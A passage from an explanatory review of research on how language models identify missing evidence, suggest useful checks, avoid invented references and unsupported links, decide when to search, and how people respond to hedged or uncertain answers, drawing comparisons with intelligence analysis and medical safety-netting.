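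GPT-5 had the opposite fault on these puzzles. It nearly always collected enough information, but it kept asking questions afterwards in 82% of runs with three missing facts. On the gene problems, though, it stopped too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested under fewer conditions, was among the best models on the gene problems but among the worst on the logic puzzles. A model's record in one subject is therefore a poor guide to whether it can name the missing evidence in another.

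A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. On the logic puzzles, runs where the first question missed but the second found a needed fact ended with enough information almost as often as runs where the first question found one. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. Models also often collected more of the needed facts when they spread the same number of questions over several turns instead of asking them all at once.

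An admission of ignorance usually has to name the evidence in a single message, which is awkward when the order of gathering it can matter. One solution is to name the first fact to find, then say what to look for next depending on the answer. In the medical problems, for example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic changes which examination should come next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave worse final answers even when they eventually collected every fact.

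In all these tests, the model was instructed to consider what was missing. Users seldom give such an instruction. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports. They first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their questions after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information to the first, such as a time period, a technical term or the criteria for a comparison.

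Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred such details in existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents. The reports written from incomplete questions met fewer of the original requirements, but their citations supported their claims about as well. The agents had trouble noticing that something was missing, and even when they noticed, they often carried on without asking. A user reading such a report sees sound citations but no sign that the agent guessed what the question meant.

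### Would the requested evidence be enough?

A model can always say that it needs more information. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. A request is sufficient if getting exactly what the model asked for, and nothing else, would determine the missing detail.

Their 660 test cases are descriptions of machine learning methods, each with one detail missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In 163 cases, programmers or researchers had run into the problem when they tried to use or reproduce a published method. Ma and colleagues created the other 497 by altering one detail in a complete description.

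One description involves a model made up of many smaller networks, called experts. A gating network picks a few experts for each piece of text, and one shared expert always runs. The description calls for a simpler model the same size as the "activated" part, but doesn't define which parts count as activated. The last request in the table paraphrases one from DeepSeek-V3.2, and the first two are invented for comparison.

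| Request | A reply that supplies exactly that | Is the gap closed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Please give more details about the simpler model." | "It has twelve layers." | No |
| "Does the shared expert count?" | "Yes." | No, the other parts remain open |
| "Which parts count: the shared expert, the gating network, the selected experts?" | "The shared expert and the two selected experts." | Yes |

A generic request for more information is inadequate because someone can answer it truthfully and cooperatively without supplying the missing fact. If a model doesn't know the year a bridge opened and says "I'd need more information about the bridge," a user could reply with a photograph that doesn't show the year. "I'd need a newspaper report of the opening" is adequate because it names evidence that would give the year.

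A specific request can still be too narrow. In another case, the description didn't explain how to feed outside data into a forecasting model called TimeMixer. GPT-5.6-Sol asked which of two inputs should receive the data. For one of those inputs, the programmer also needs to know whether to switch off a setting that treats each variable separately, and a full answer to GPT-5.6-Sol's question might not mention that. This is a small version of the error in MT-InfoSeek, where models underestimated how many facts were missing.

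A model can pass the sufficiency test on a question of fact by asking for the answer itself. When asked what year a bridge opened, it can reply "I'd need to know the year the bridge opened," and that information would settle the question. This is harmless in IdeaAMBIG, where the request goes to an author who knows the answer, but useless to someone who has just asked the model for the year. The constraint problems avoid this by leaving the target off the list of things that can be asked for, and an admission of ignorance needs the same rule.

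To count as successful, a request also had to address the right gap and avoid assuming an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 judged this with access to the hidden answer, and Ma and colleagues checked its judgements against those of people. On the real cases, 81% of GPT-5.6-Sol's requests succeeded when they told it what the gap was, compared with 14% when it had to find the gap itself. It seldom assumed an answer in either condition, so most of its failed requests failed because they asked about the wrong thing.

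A separate test of finding the gap gave similar results. GPT-5.6-Sol named the intended gap in 16% of the real cases, a neighbouring one in 18% and a different one in 66%. Ma and colleagues checked whether descriptions had a second genuine gap, which could make this scoring unfair. They found a single main gap in 91% of the original real cases, and they repaired, split or dropped the problematic ones.

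The format was a bigger problem, because the model had to classify the gap as well as describe it. On a sample of 50 real cases, it did both correctly in 10%. When it only had to describe the gap, human judges accepted 40% of its answers. People still did substantially better on the same sample. The model was also much worse at locating small gaps than large ones. It located 34% of the gaps in which a whole component was missing or undefined, but only 9% of the rest.

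GPT-5.6-Sol was also unreliable at noticing gaps in these descriptions. It accepted 31% of the incomplete ones as complete and rejected 34% of the complete ones. The near-perfect noticing in MT-InfoSeek may therefore depend on short logic puzzles with all the rules spelled out.

Ma and colleagues also gave the model the missing detail. In 50 real cases, this raised the share of descriptions it could complete properly from 14% to 98%. In a study of 20 altered cases, the model wrote code from the descriptions. Adding the missing detail raised the share of programs that ran from 70% to 95%, and the share that did what the method's designers intended from 30% to 90%.

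### Which evidence is worth getting?

Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally costly, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. In practice one fact may take a phone call and another an afternoon in an archive. Decision theorists compare such options by their value of information, the expected gain from learning a fact before making a decision:

value of information = expected cost of the best decision now − expected cost if one decides after learning the fact

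Suppose an engineer wants to repair the county bridge. The county protects bridges that opened before 1930, and the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that this is one of them. A permit to repair a protected bridge costs $300, and repairing one without a permit carries a $1,000 fine. Going ahead without a permit has an expected cost of $500, so with no further evidence the engineer should buy the permit.

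A newspaper report of the opening would settle the question. The engineer would then buy a permit only if the bridge was protected, at an expected cost of $150. The report is therefore worth $300 − $150 = $150, so searching the archive isn't worthwhile if it costs $160.

The register is less conclusive. Suppose that for 20% of the bridges that opened before 1930, it lists the date of a rebuilding in 1930 or later instead of the opening date, and that it puts all other bridges on the correct side of 1930.

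| Register lists | Chance of this | Chance the bridge is protected | Best decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year before 1930 | 40% | 100% | Buy the permit | $300 |
| 1930 or later | 60% | 17% | Don't buy it | $167 |

The expected cost with the register is 0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $167, or about $220, so the register is worth $80. If the phone call costs $5, the engineer should make it. The newspaper is stronger evidence, but the register is better value for money. Even if the register lists 1930 or later, the archive search would be worth only about $117, still less than its price.

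If the permit and the fine cost ten times as much, the best plan is to call the register first and search the archive only if the register lists 1930 or later.

A model usually can't calculate these values, because it doesn't know the costs, but it can say which evidence would settle the question and which would only help.

### How analysts and forecasters do it

Intelligence analysts often face questions that the available evidence can't yet settle, such as whether a government will attack its neighbour. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analysis in US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to explain what makes their judgements uncertain. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change a judgement if detected. Field hospitals near the border might be one such indicator, since they would be evidence of a coming attack, though not proof.

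The directive also separates how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that estimate. An attack judged "unlikely" on weak evidence deserves a closer watch than one judged equally unlikely on strong evidence, because the first judgement could change quickly.

Some indicators are much more informative than others. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find good ones with a method it calls conditional trees. For a 2024 report, it interviewed AI experts and skilled forecasters about which earlier events would most change their estimates of the risk from AI. For each event, forecasters estimate how likely it is, and how likely the final outcome would be with and without it. These two cases are branches of the tree, and each can split again on a later event.

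To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a forecaster gives a bridge under construction a 60% chance of opening on time.

| Event to watch for | Chance of the event | Chance of opening on time if it happens | If it doesn't | Average change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steel arrives by March | 50% | 90% | 30% | 30 points |
| The contractor goes bankrupt | 2% | 1% | 61% | 2 points |

Bankruptcy would change the forecast more, but it's so unlikely that the forecaster usually learns almost nothing by checking for it. So a model asked about the opening date should mention the steel first, but it might easily name bankruptcy instead because that is the more dramatic answer to "What would change your mind?"

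The institute found that its average question about events up to 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The comparison relies on estimates from a small group of skilled forecasters, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The institute also uses "value of information" to mean how far an answer would move a forecast, whereas the engineer's calculation measures how much an answer would improve a decision. A forecast can change a lot without changing the decision.

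### When no obtainable evidence would settle it

Every problem in MT-InfoSeek has a sufficient set by design, but Huang and colleagues note that in practice some gaps cannot be closed with any available evidence. Their definition suggests a way to recognise these cases, which is to check whether two different answers would still fit all the evidence the asker could obtain.

Suppose the only surviving evidence about the bridge is the report on the 1938 flood and the dates of other concrete bridges in the county. This evidence fits an opening in either 1927 or 1931. If the model mentions evidence that may never turn up, such as a dated photograph in a family album, it shouldn't present finding it as the next step. But it can point out a narrower question that the surviving evidence settles, such as whether the bridge was standing by the time of the flood.

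Sometimes a question is hard to answer because its wording is ambiguous. If the county let pedestrians onto the bridge in May and cars in July, the user may have every relevant fact and still not know when it "opened". Another document won't help unless it shows which meaning matters, for example by showing how the county's protection rule defines the term. The model should give both dates and ask which one the user needs.

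Evidence alone may not settle a question of value. Traffic counts and construction costs are relevant to whether a county should have built a bridge, but people who agree on all of them can still disagree about how much a shorter journey was worth. A model can list the facts that would change most people's minds and identify the disagreement that would remain.

This approach is limited by what the model knows about the available evidence. The constraint problems come with a complete list of facts to ask about, but there is no such list of the records in a county's attics and archives. A model can therefore usually say only that it knows of no record that would settle the question, not that none exists.

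## What makes a suggested check worth making?

A suggested check is worth making if its source exists, is relevant to the question, takes less effort than searching without help, and gives a result the asker can read. Models often fail to meet the first two conditions because they invent references and link to pages that don't support their claims.

A useful check is also specific, naming a tool, record, test or person and the result to expect. "Consult an expert" leaves the asker to work out which expert to call and what to ask. For the county bridge, a model could write, "Ask the highway department for the bridge register, which should list a year between 1920 and 1938." If the register lists 1962, the asker can then tell that something may be wrong. The bridge may have been rebuilt that year, or the clerk may have looked up the wrong bridge.

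A suggestion can name its source and still be useless, as in these invented examples:

| Suggested check | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| "See page 41 of *Concrete Bridges of the County*." | The model made the book up. |
| "Read the plaque on the bridge." | The plaque lists the county commissioners but no date. |
| "Read the county's newspapers from 1920 to 1938." | The asker would have to do nearly all the searching anyway. |
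| "Measure how deep carbonation has gone into the concrete." | The result is a depth in millimetres, which only an engineer could turn into an age. |

The md5 command that OpenAI recommends for hashing "gremlin" has all four properties, since it is already on many computers and prints the answer immediately.

### Invented references

A model that writes references from memory can invent them as easily as it invents dates. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55% of replies, the title matched no paper in four indexes of published work. The rate ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B, a small model, and was 35% across the five models first released in 2026.

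Some replies gave a real title with the wrong identifier. In one, the title of a cardiovascular study came with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. When the identifier led to the right paper, the journal was correct in 97% of references and the year in 96%, but the full author list was correct in only 52%. In most of the wrong lists, the model named the first author correctly and invented the rest.

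An asker can still find a paper if the reference gets a few coauthors wrong. If the paper is invented, the asker may spend longer searching than they would have without the reference, because failing to find a paper doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. A model can reduce this risk by giving only the parts of a reference it is sure of, just as it can give the year of an event without the day. If it isn't sure of any paper, it can suggest a database and search terms, which may turn up nothing but won't leave the asker looking for a paper that doesn't exist.

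Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined 52% of requests, saying it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information. It invented 21% of the references it did give, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined, invented 13%. So a model that often admits ignorance can still be unreliable when it does offer a source.

Other tests also found large differences between models. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models supplied references for academic writing, and the share of references they invented ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models with the lowest rates also gave the fewest references. *GhostCite* (2026) covered 13 models and found that the share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan.

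### Links that don't support the claim

Models that search the web can link to real pages, but they still give some dead links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found that between 5% and 18% of the links were dead. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this test, the models had invented between 3% and 13% of all their links. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed.

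A working link to the wrong page usually wastes more of the asker's time than a dead link, because the asker has to read the page to discover that it doesn't help. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions and write reports with links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But according to an LLM judge, the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the linked claims, depending on the model, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest.

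These figures may be somewhat harsh, because when a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every unlinked sentence before it, including any the model had added from general knowledge. Still, a reader can't tell which sentences the link is meant to cover either.

The problem got worse as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic, so a long list of relevant sources is poor evidence that a report is accurate.

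Older models had similar trouble. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some uncited claims were supported by search results that the model never showed the user.

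### When the model should run the check itself

If a model can run a check quickly, it should usually do so and report the result. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether links work, and the share of dead links fell sharply:

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

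The final figure for GPT-5.1 is a little doubtful, because Rao and colleagues report that 1.8% of its final links were probably invented, and an invented link is a kind of dead link. The tool also couldn't classify between 10% and 20% of links, often because a website blocked it. For a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of links were still dead because it kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

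A link checker tests only whether a page exists. To learn whether the page supports a claim, the model has to read it, and models often don't. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested seven model configurations on facts that had changed since training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Searching raised their accuracy at judging claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. But many replies relied on snippets, the few lines of text shown with each search result. Of these replies, 6.4% were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

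In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. In a separate test, Gemma 4 31B accepted an outdated sports claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page itself, and in none when the researchers gave it the page.

A link can be a good check even when the answer beside it is wrong. When models gave an outdated answer to an open question and cited a source for it, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. An asker who opened the link would have found the error. The PayPal link was less helpful. It led to an old article that agreed with the model, so the asker would also have had to notice the date.

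The model has to leave some checks to the asker because they involve a paper register, a private medical record or a look at the bridge itself. It should then make clear that it hasn't seen the source. A bridge register is likely to list a year, for example, but the model can't guarantee that this one does.

### Searching when it doesn't help

Models also search for answers that no search could find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or left out a detail, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state.

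Giving the models a search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of replies that properly abstained on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly.

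Every model used more computing per correct reply when it could search, and the average doubled. For most models, the mistake that used the most computing was answering a question that had no answer. As o4-mini's search limit rose, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining.

Xie and colleagues suggest this happens because documents mostly record what people know and seldom mention what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated there was no answer. The models abstained at least 89% of the time when every document did so, and at most 20% of the time when none did. The questions in these two groups may have differed in other ways, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

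Three simple methods helped six of the models abstain when they should: telling them they could abstain, showing them examples, and having them judge first whether the question had an answer. Each method raised proper abstentions from about 50% to between 60% and 63%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. Before searching, a model could also check whether any search result could settle the question. If the user asks for the capital of Georgia, none could, because no page can reveal which Georgia the user means.

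The test doesn't measure whether searching made the abstentions more useful, because it gives the same credit to "I don't know" as to a reply with partial information. A search that finds no opening date for the bridge could still turn up the report on the 1938 flood, which would narrow the range of possible dates.

### Do explanations help people spot errors?

Sometimes a model offers an explanation instead of a source, and the asker has to judge the answer from the explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well an explanation lets a reader tell whether an answer is right, which they call error verifiability.

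They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether each answer was right and whether raters judged it correctly without an explanation. They then showed raters the explanations and averaged the share of correct judgements across the four groups. Someone who accepts every answer scores 100% on the two groups of right answers and 0% on the two groups of wrong ones, so their average is 50% however accurate the model is.

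Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is too small to show that explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The rest of the measurements come from three LLM judges. More accurate models tended to score lower on error verifiability, mainly because the judges missed more of those models' errors.

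Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the explanations without changing the answers. Three of the rewrites changed the style, making the text more structured, more professional or simpler. Another pointed out where the answer disagreed with several other attempts at the same question. For factual questions, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and mark the doubtful ones. The table shows the lowest and highest change in the score across three small models.

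| Rewriting method | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | General knowledge | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of style | −0.02 to +0.03 | −0.08 to −0.02 | 0.00 to +0.04 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Comparison with other attempts | +0.02 to +0.06 | +0.03 to +0.08 | 0.00 to +0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
| Fact check by Claude | Not tested | Not tested | +0.05 to +0.09 | +0.03 to +0.07 |

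Comparing attempts helped consistently in mathematics, where a mistake often makes the attempts disagree. In one case, the judges caught 61% of hard-to-spot errors, up from 42%. For factual questions, only the outside fact check helped consistently. Rewording the least confident replies to sound unsure made little difference, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to their errors.

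Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rewritten explanations on people. The fact check also came from Claude, a much stronger model than the ones that wrote the answers, so a judge who follows its notes may just be trusting the stronger model. Even so, the results suggest that an explanation is a weak substitute for a source. The claim that the county built hardly any concrete arches before 1920 may sound convincing, but the asker can't check it from the explanation alone.

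### Safety-netting in general practice

Family doctors often have to send patients home without a firm diagnosis. To reduce the risk, they use safety-netting, which means telling patients how to recognise that they need more help and where to get it. Roger Neighbour, who introduced the term in 1987, advised doctors to ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

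*Patients’ and clinicians’ views on the appropriate use of safety-netting advice* lists four things to tell the patient. The invented examples below show how a model could follow the same pattern.

| Component | Doctor, about a cough | Model, about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The uncertainty | "It's probably a virus, but I can't be certain." | "I don't know the year, but it's probably between 1920 and 1938." |
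| What to expect | "It should clear up within three weeks." | "The county register should list a year in that range." |
| Warning signs | "Watch for blood when you cough, or chest pain." | "A later year may be the date of a rebuilding." |
| When and how to get help | "If you see blood, or it lasts longer than three weeks, come back." | "If so, look for a newspaper report of the opening." |

Doctors don't always give advice this specific. For *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (2026), Edwards, Caddick and colleagues studied recordings of 96 calls with 20 doctors in south-west England. They classed advice as generic if it said only something like "come back if it gets worse", and as specific if it named a new symptom or a timeframe. Doctors gave safety-netting advice in 60% of calls. About 65% of the pieces of advice included something specific, but about the same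 share didn't say how soon to act. Advice given as the call was ending was usually generic. A model that ends its reply with "consult a professional" is also giving generic advice.

*Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 95 documents and made 15 recommendations, including that doctors explain their reasons, give patients something to take away, and explicitly invite them to return, even with the same symptoms. The review also found that demonstrating a test made it clearer than describing it. One example is the tumbler test for meningococcal disease, in which a parent presses a glass against a rash to see whether it fades. Most of the research was interviews and other non-experimental work, and only 2 of the 64 research articles were randomised trials.

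There is more experimental evidence for sick children. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 30 studies. Written advice was associated with 26% lower odds of a return visit and 34% lower odds of an antibiotic prescription, although the certainty of the evidence on prescriptions was very low. But in two smaller studies where doctors also asked parents about their worries, the odds of a prescription were 89% higher than with usual care.

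Fewer return visits could mean that parents coped better at home, or that some stayed away when they should have come back. Safety-netting is supposed to bring back seriously ill children, and neither prescriptions nor the total number of visits shows whether it does.

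## How do people respond when a model or an expert admits ignorance?

A plain "I'm not sure" often makes people trust a model or a doctor less, although it can stop them from accepting a wrong answer. People respond better when the admission comes with something they can use, such as a list of possibilities. But much of this evidence shows only what people like or trust, not whether they end up with the right answer.

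People don't always prefer or trust the reply that leads them to the right answer. Someone may like a reply that invents a date for the county bridge because it's short, and trust the model more because it sounds sure. Someone who gets a range of dates and a suggestion to call the highway department may find the reply tiresome and think less of the model, but end up with the correct date, 1927.

### Trust and accuracy after "I'm not sure"

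Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Everyone could also search the web.

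| | No hedges | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Answered correctly when the system was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

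The first-person hedge raised accuracy by nine percentage points and made people less willing to use the system. The general hedge had weaker effects that could be due to chance. A developer who looked only at willingness to use the system would have dropped the wording that improved accuracy most.

The hedges seem to have made people warier of the system as a whole. Participants in the first-person group were right on 76% of questions with a hedged answer and 74% of questions with an unhedged one, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges.

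Participants also inferred different reasons for the doubt from the two wordings. About 21% of the first-person group attributed it to the system's own limits, compared with 7% of the other group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. If a model answers "It's not clear when the bridge opened", the user may conclude that the records are poor, when the model never learned the date.

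The strength of the hedge matters too. In a trivia experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But 4% is far below the 70% or more who agreed with hedged answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that those answers came with an explanation and links.

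### When people check

A hedge is most useful if it leads people to check the right things. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted Kim and colleagues' design to study this, with 192 university graduates in four groups of 48. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, half of them wrong, and participants could open links or search Google before deciding. One group saw plain answers, and the others saw the model's uncertainty in one of these forms:

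- a single score for the whole answer
- shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score

The diagram reduced checking. Participants who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with plain answers, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. The link figures are doubtful, because the diagram group's rate was 12% when the model was right and 20% when it was wrong in a separate analysis in the same paper.

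The diagram group's remaining searches were better targeted, though. People in that group searched on 34% of questions where the model was wrong and 16% of those where it was right, while the group with plain answers showed no clear difference.

Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, by similar amounts for right and wrong answers. Since half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. Scores for whole answers lowered participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09, and the diagram lowered it to 3.96. The accuracy gain that Kim and colleagues found with a short hedge did not appear when the model's doubts were shown as scores and shading.

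The diagram result suggests that a useful admission of ignorance can also discourage further research. If a reply lays out the flood report and the history of concrete arches, the user may feel that the research is done and never call the highway department.

Weaker evidence suggests that a hedge prompts people to open a source. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people trivia answers with a button that opened the source. Participants pressed it for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. When they opened a source that supported the answer, they accepted the answer 58% of the time, compared with 16% when the source was unrelated.

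Some of the pilot's other figures imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one. This difference is hard to explain, because they had no obvious way to tell these answers apart without looking. In Kim and colleagues' much larger experiment, hedges had no clear effect on link clicks, though people in the first-person group reported using their own web searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

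### Searching, asking again or letting it go

People don't check every doubt, and they don't check all doubts in the same way. For Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, 12 daily users of language models read biographies and explanations written by a small model, marked anything they doubted and described what they would do about it. Their usual choices were:

| What the reader doubted | Usual response |
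|---|---|
| An exact date, name or number | Search the web |
| A vague statement or unfamiliar term | Ask the same model again |
| A whole passage | Ask for a new version or summary, try another model, or drop the passage |
| A minor point, or one that would take long to check | Let the doubt stand |

This suggests that the help a model offers should depend on what the person is unsure about. Someone unsure about a year can check a register if the model names one, while someone confused by a technical term needs a clearer explanation. The last row also implies that people will ignore some good suggestions because finding the answer isn't worth the effort.

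Mei and colleagues then built U-Lens, a tool that marks doubtful parts of a long reply, ranks them, explains what might be wrong, and suggests how to check. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both tools on different texts and could make up to five checks on each text before passing it to an imagined teammate.

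With U-Lens, participants finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and reported less mental effort. The tool clearly helped them choose what to check, since they spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on error-free text, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display. It's less clear that it helped them reach the right conclusion. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly, compared with 62.5%, but a difference of this size could be chance in such a small study.

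Participants followed the tool's main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks. The suggestion could help even when they did something else, and 10 of the 18 said it helped them decide what to ask or look for. But some people stopped reading critically outside the marked passages, and one said they would never check an unmarked sentence. Similarly, a model that admits doubt about the bridge's opening year might make its claim about the builder seem more reliable than it is.

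### Offering possibilities instead of only "not sure"

*Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies of how doctors word their doubts. In one of these, Bhise and colleagues (2018) had 71 parents read about a child whose stomach pain had lasted three weeks and whose test results were inconclusive. The doctor said either that they were not sure of the diagnosis, that the pain could have any of several causes, or that one kind of cause was most likely.

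Parents who read "not sure" thought the doctor was less competent and less trustworthy, and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions, than parents in the other two groups, who gave similar ratings. The parents were judging an imagined visit, so the experiment couldn't measure whether any of the wordings led to a better diagnosis.

The study also can't show whether parents reacted badly to "not sure" itself or to the lack of a list of causes. No group read "I'm not sure, but it could be one of these", which is the combination a useful admission would normally contain. According to The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you're not sure*, the doctor also comforted every parent and described the same plan of further visits and tests. Parents still reacted badly to the plain "not sure" despite the plan, but since every parent heard the plan, nobody can tell how much it helped.

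Studies of real patients have had mixed results. Ogden and colleagues (2002) surveyed 550 patients of British family doctors and linked "I don't know" to lower confidence in the doctor. Patients minded less when a doctor said "I need to find out more" or looked something up. Gordon and colleagues (2000) studied 43 consultations with male patients in Oregon and found that patients were more satisfied when doctors expressed uncertainty, but only if the doctor also gave information, was positive and treated the patient as a partner. Epstein and colleagues (2007) studied 100 American doctors and found no link between saying "I don't know" and patients' ratings.

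People's responses can also depend on who admits ignorance. Cousin and colleagues (2013) found lower satisfaction when female doctors expressed uncertainty to male patients, but no such effect for male doctors. How people rate a model may therefore depend partly on what they expect of a machine, so wording that works for a doctor needs to be tested again with a model.

Chatbots offer a closer comparison for lists. In *Resilient Chatbots*, Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019) showed 203 people pairs of scripted conversations in which a chatbot misunderstood a request. In one, a customer wanted to add their daughter to a credit card, but the chatbot thought they wanted to add a new card. Participants made 1,624 comparisons between eight ways of recovering. The chatbot could carry on with its best guess, repeat its opening prompt, ask for confirmation, list requests the customer might have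 meant, or pass the conversation to a person. The other three ways showed which words it had or hadn't understood.

People preferred the list to each of the other seven responses. Pointing out the words the chatbot didn't recognise came second, and people liked that it showed them how to rephrase. Passing the customer to a person ranked last if the customer's next attempt succeeded, but second if it failed. So people may welcome a referral only after a simpler fix has failed. A model with a good range for the bridge's opening year should probably give that range before referring the user to the county office.

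*Troubleshooting Conversations* (2024) also found that suggesting what the user might have meant had a positive influence. But a chatbot's user can recognize what they meant, whereas someone given a list of possible opening years can't tell which is right and might pick the most familiar one. Ashktorab and colleagues decided in advance whether each conversation would succeed, so their rankings show people's preferences rather than how well the replies worked.

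### Liking a reply with a mistake in it

When a question leaves out a detail, a model can admit that it can't tell what the user wants and ask. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect the way people treat the answer that follows. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, each with three firm requirements. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Everyone received one good recommendation and two that broke a requirement.

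| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a good answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% |

The questions made people more satisfied and more likely to feel understood, but didn't change their general trust in the assistant. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. A clearer difference was that people who had answered questions named 23% of the faults in parts of the decision the assistant had asked about, but 37% of the faults elsewhere.

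Suppose the assistant asks whether someone would rather install a smart lock themselves or hire an installer. They choose to do it themselves, and the assistant recommends a kit that arrives in two weeks, although they need the lock installed within one. The recommendation matches the answer they just gave, which makes the missed deadline easier to overlook.

Some of the extra acceptance may reflect better-fitting answers rather than carelessness caused by the questions, because the assistant used participants' replies to tailor its answers, while people who got no questions received options chosen at random. Even so, the questions would look like an improvement on a satisfaction score, which wouldn't show that people also accepted more mistakes.

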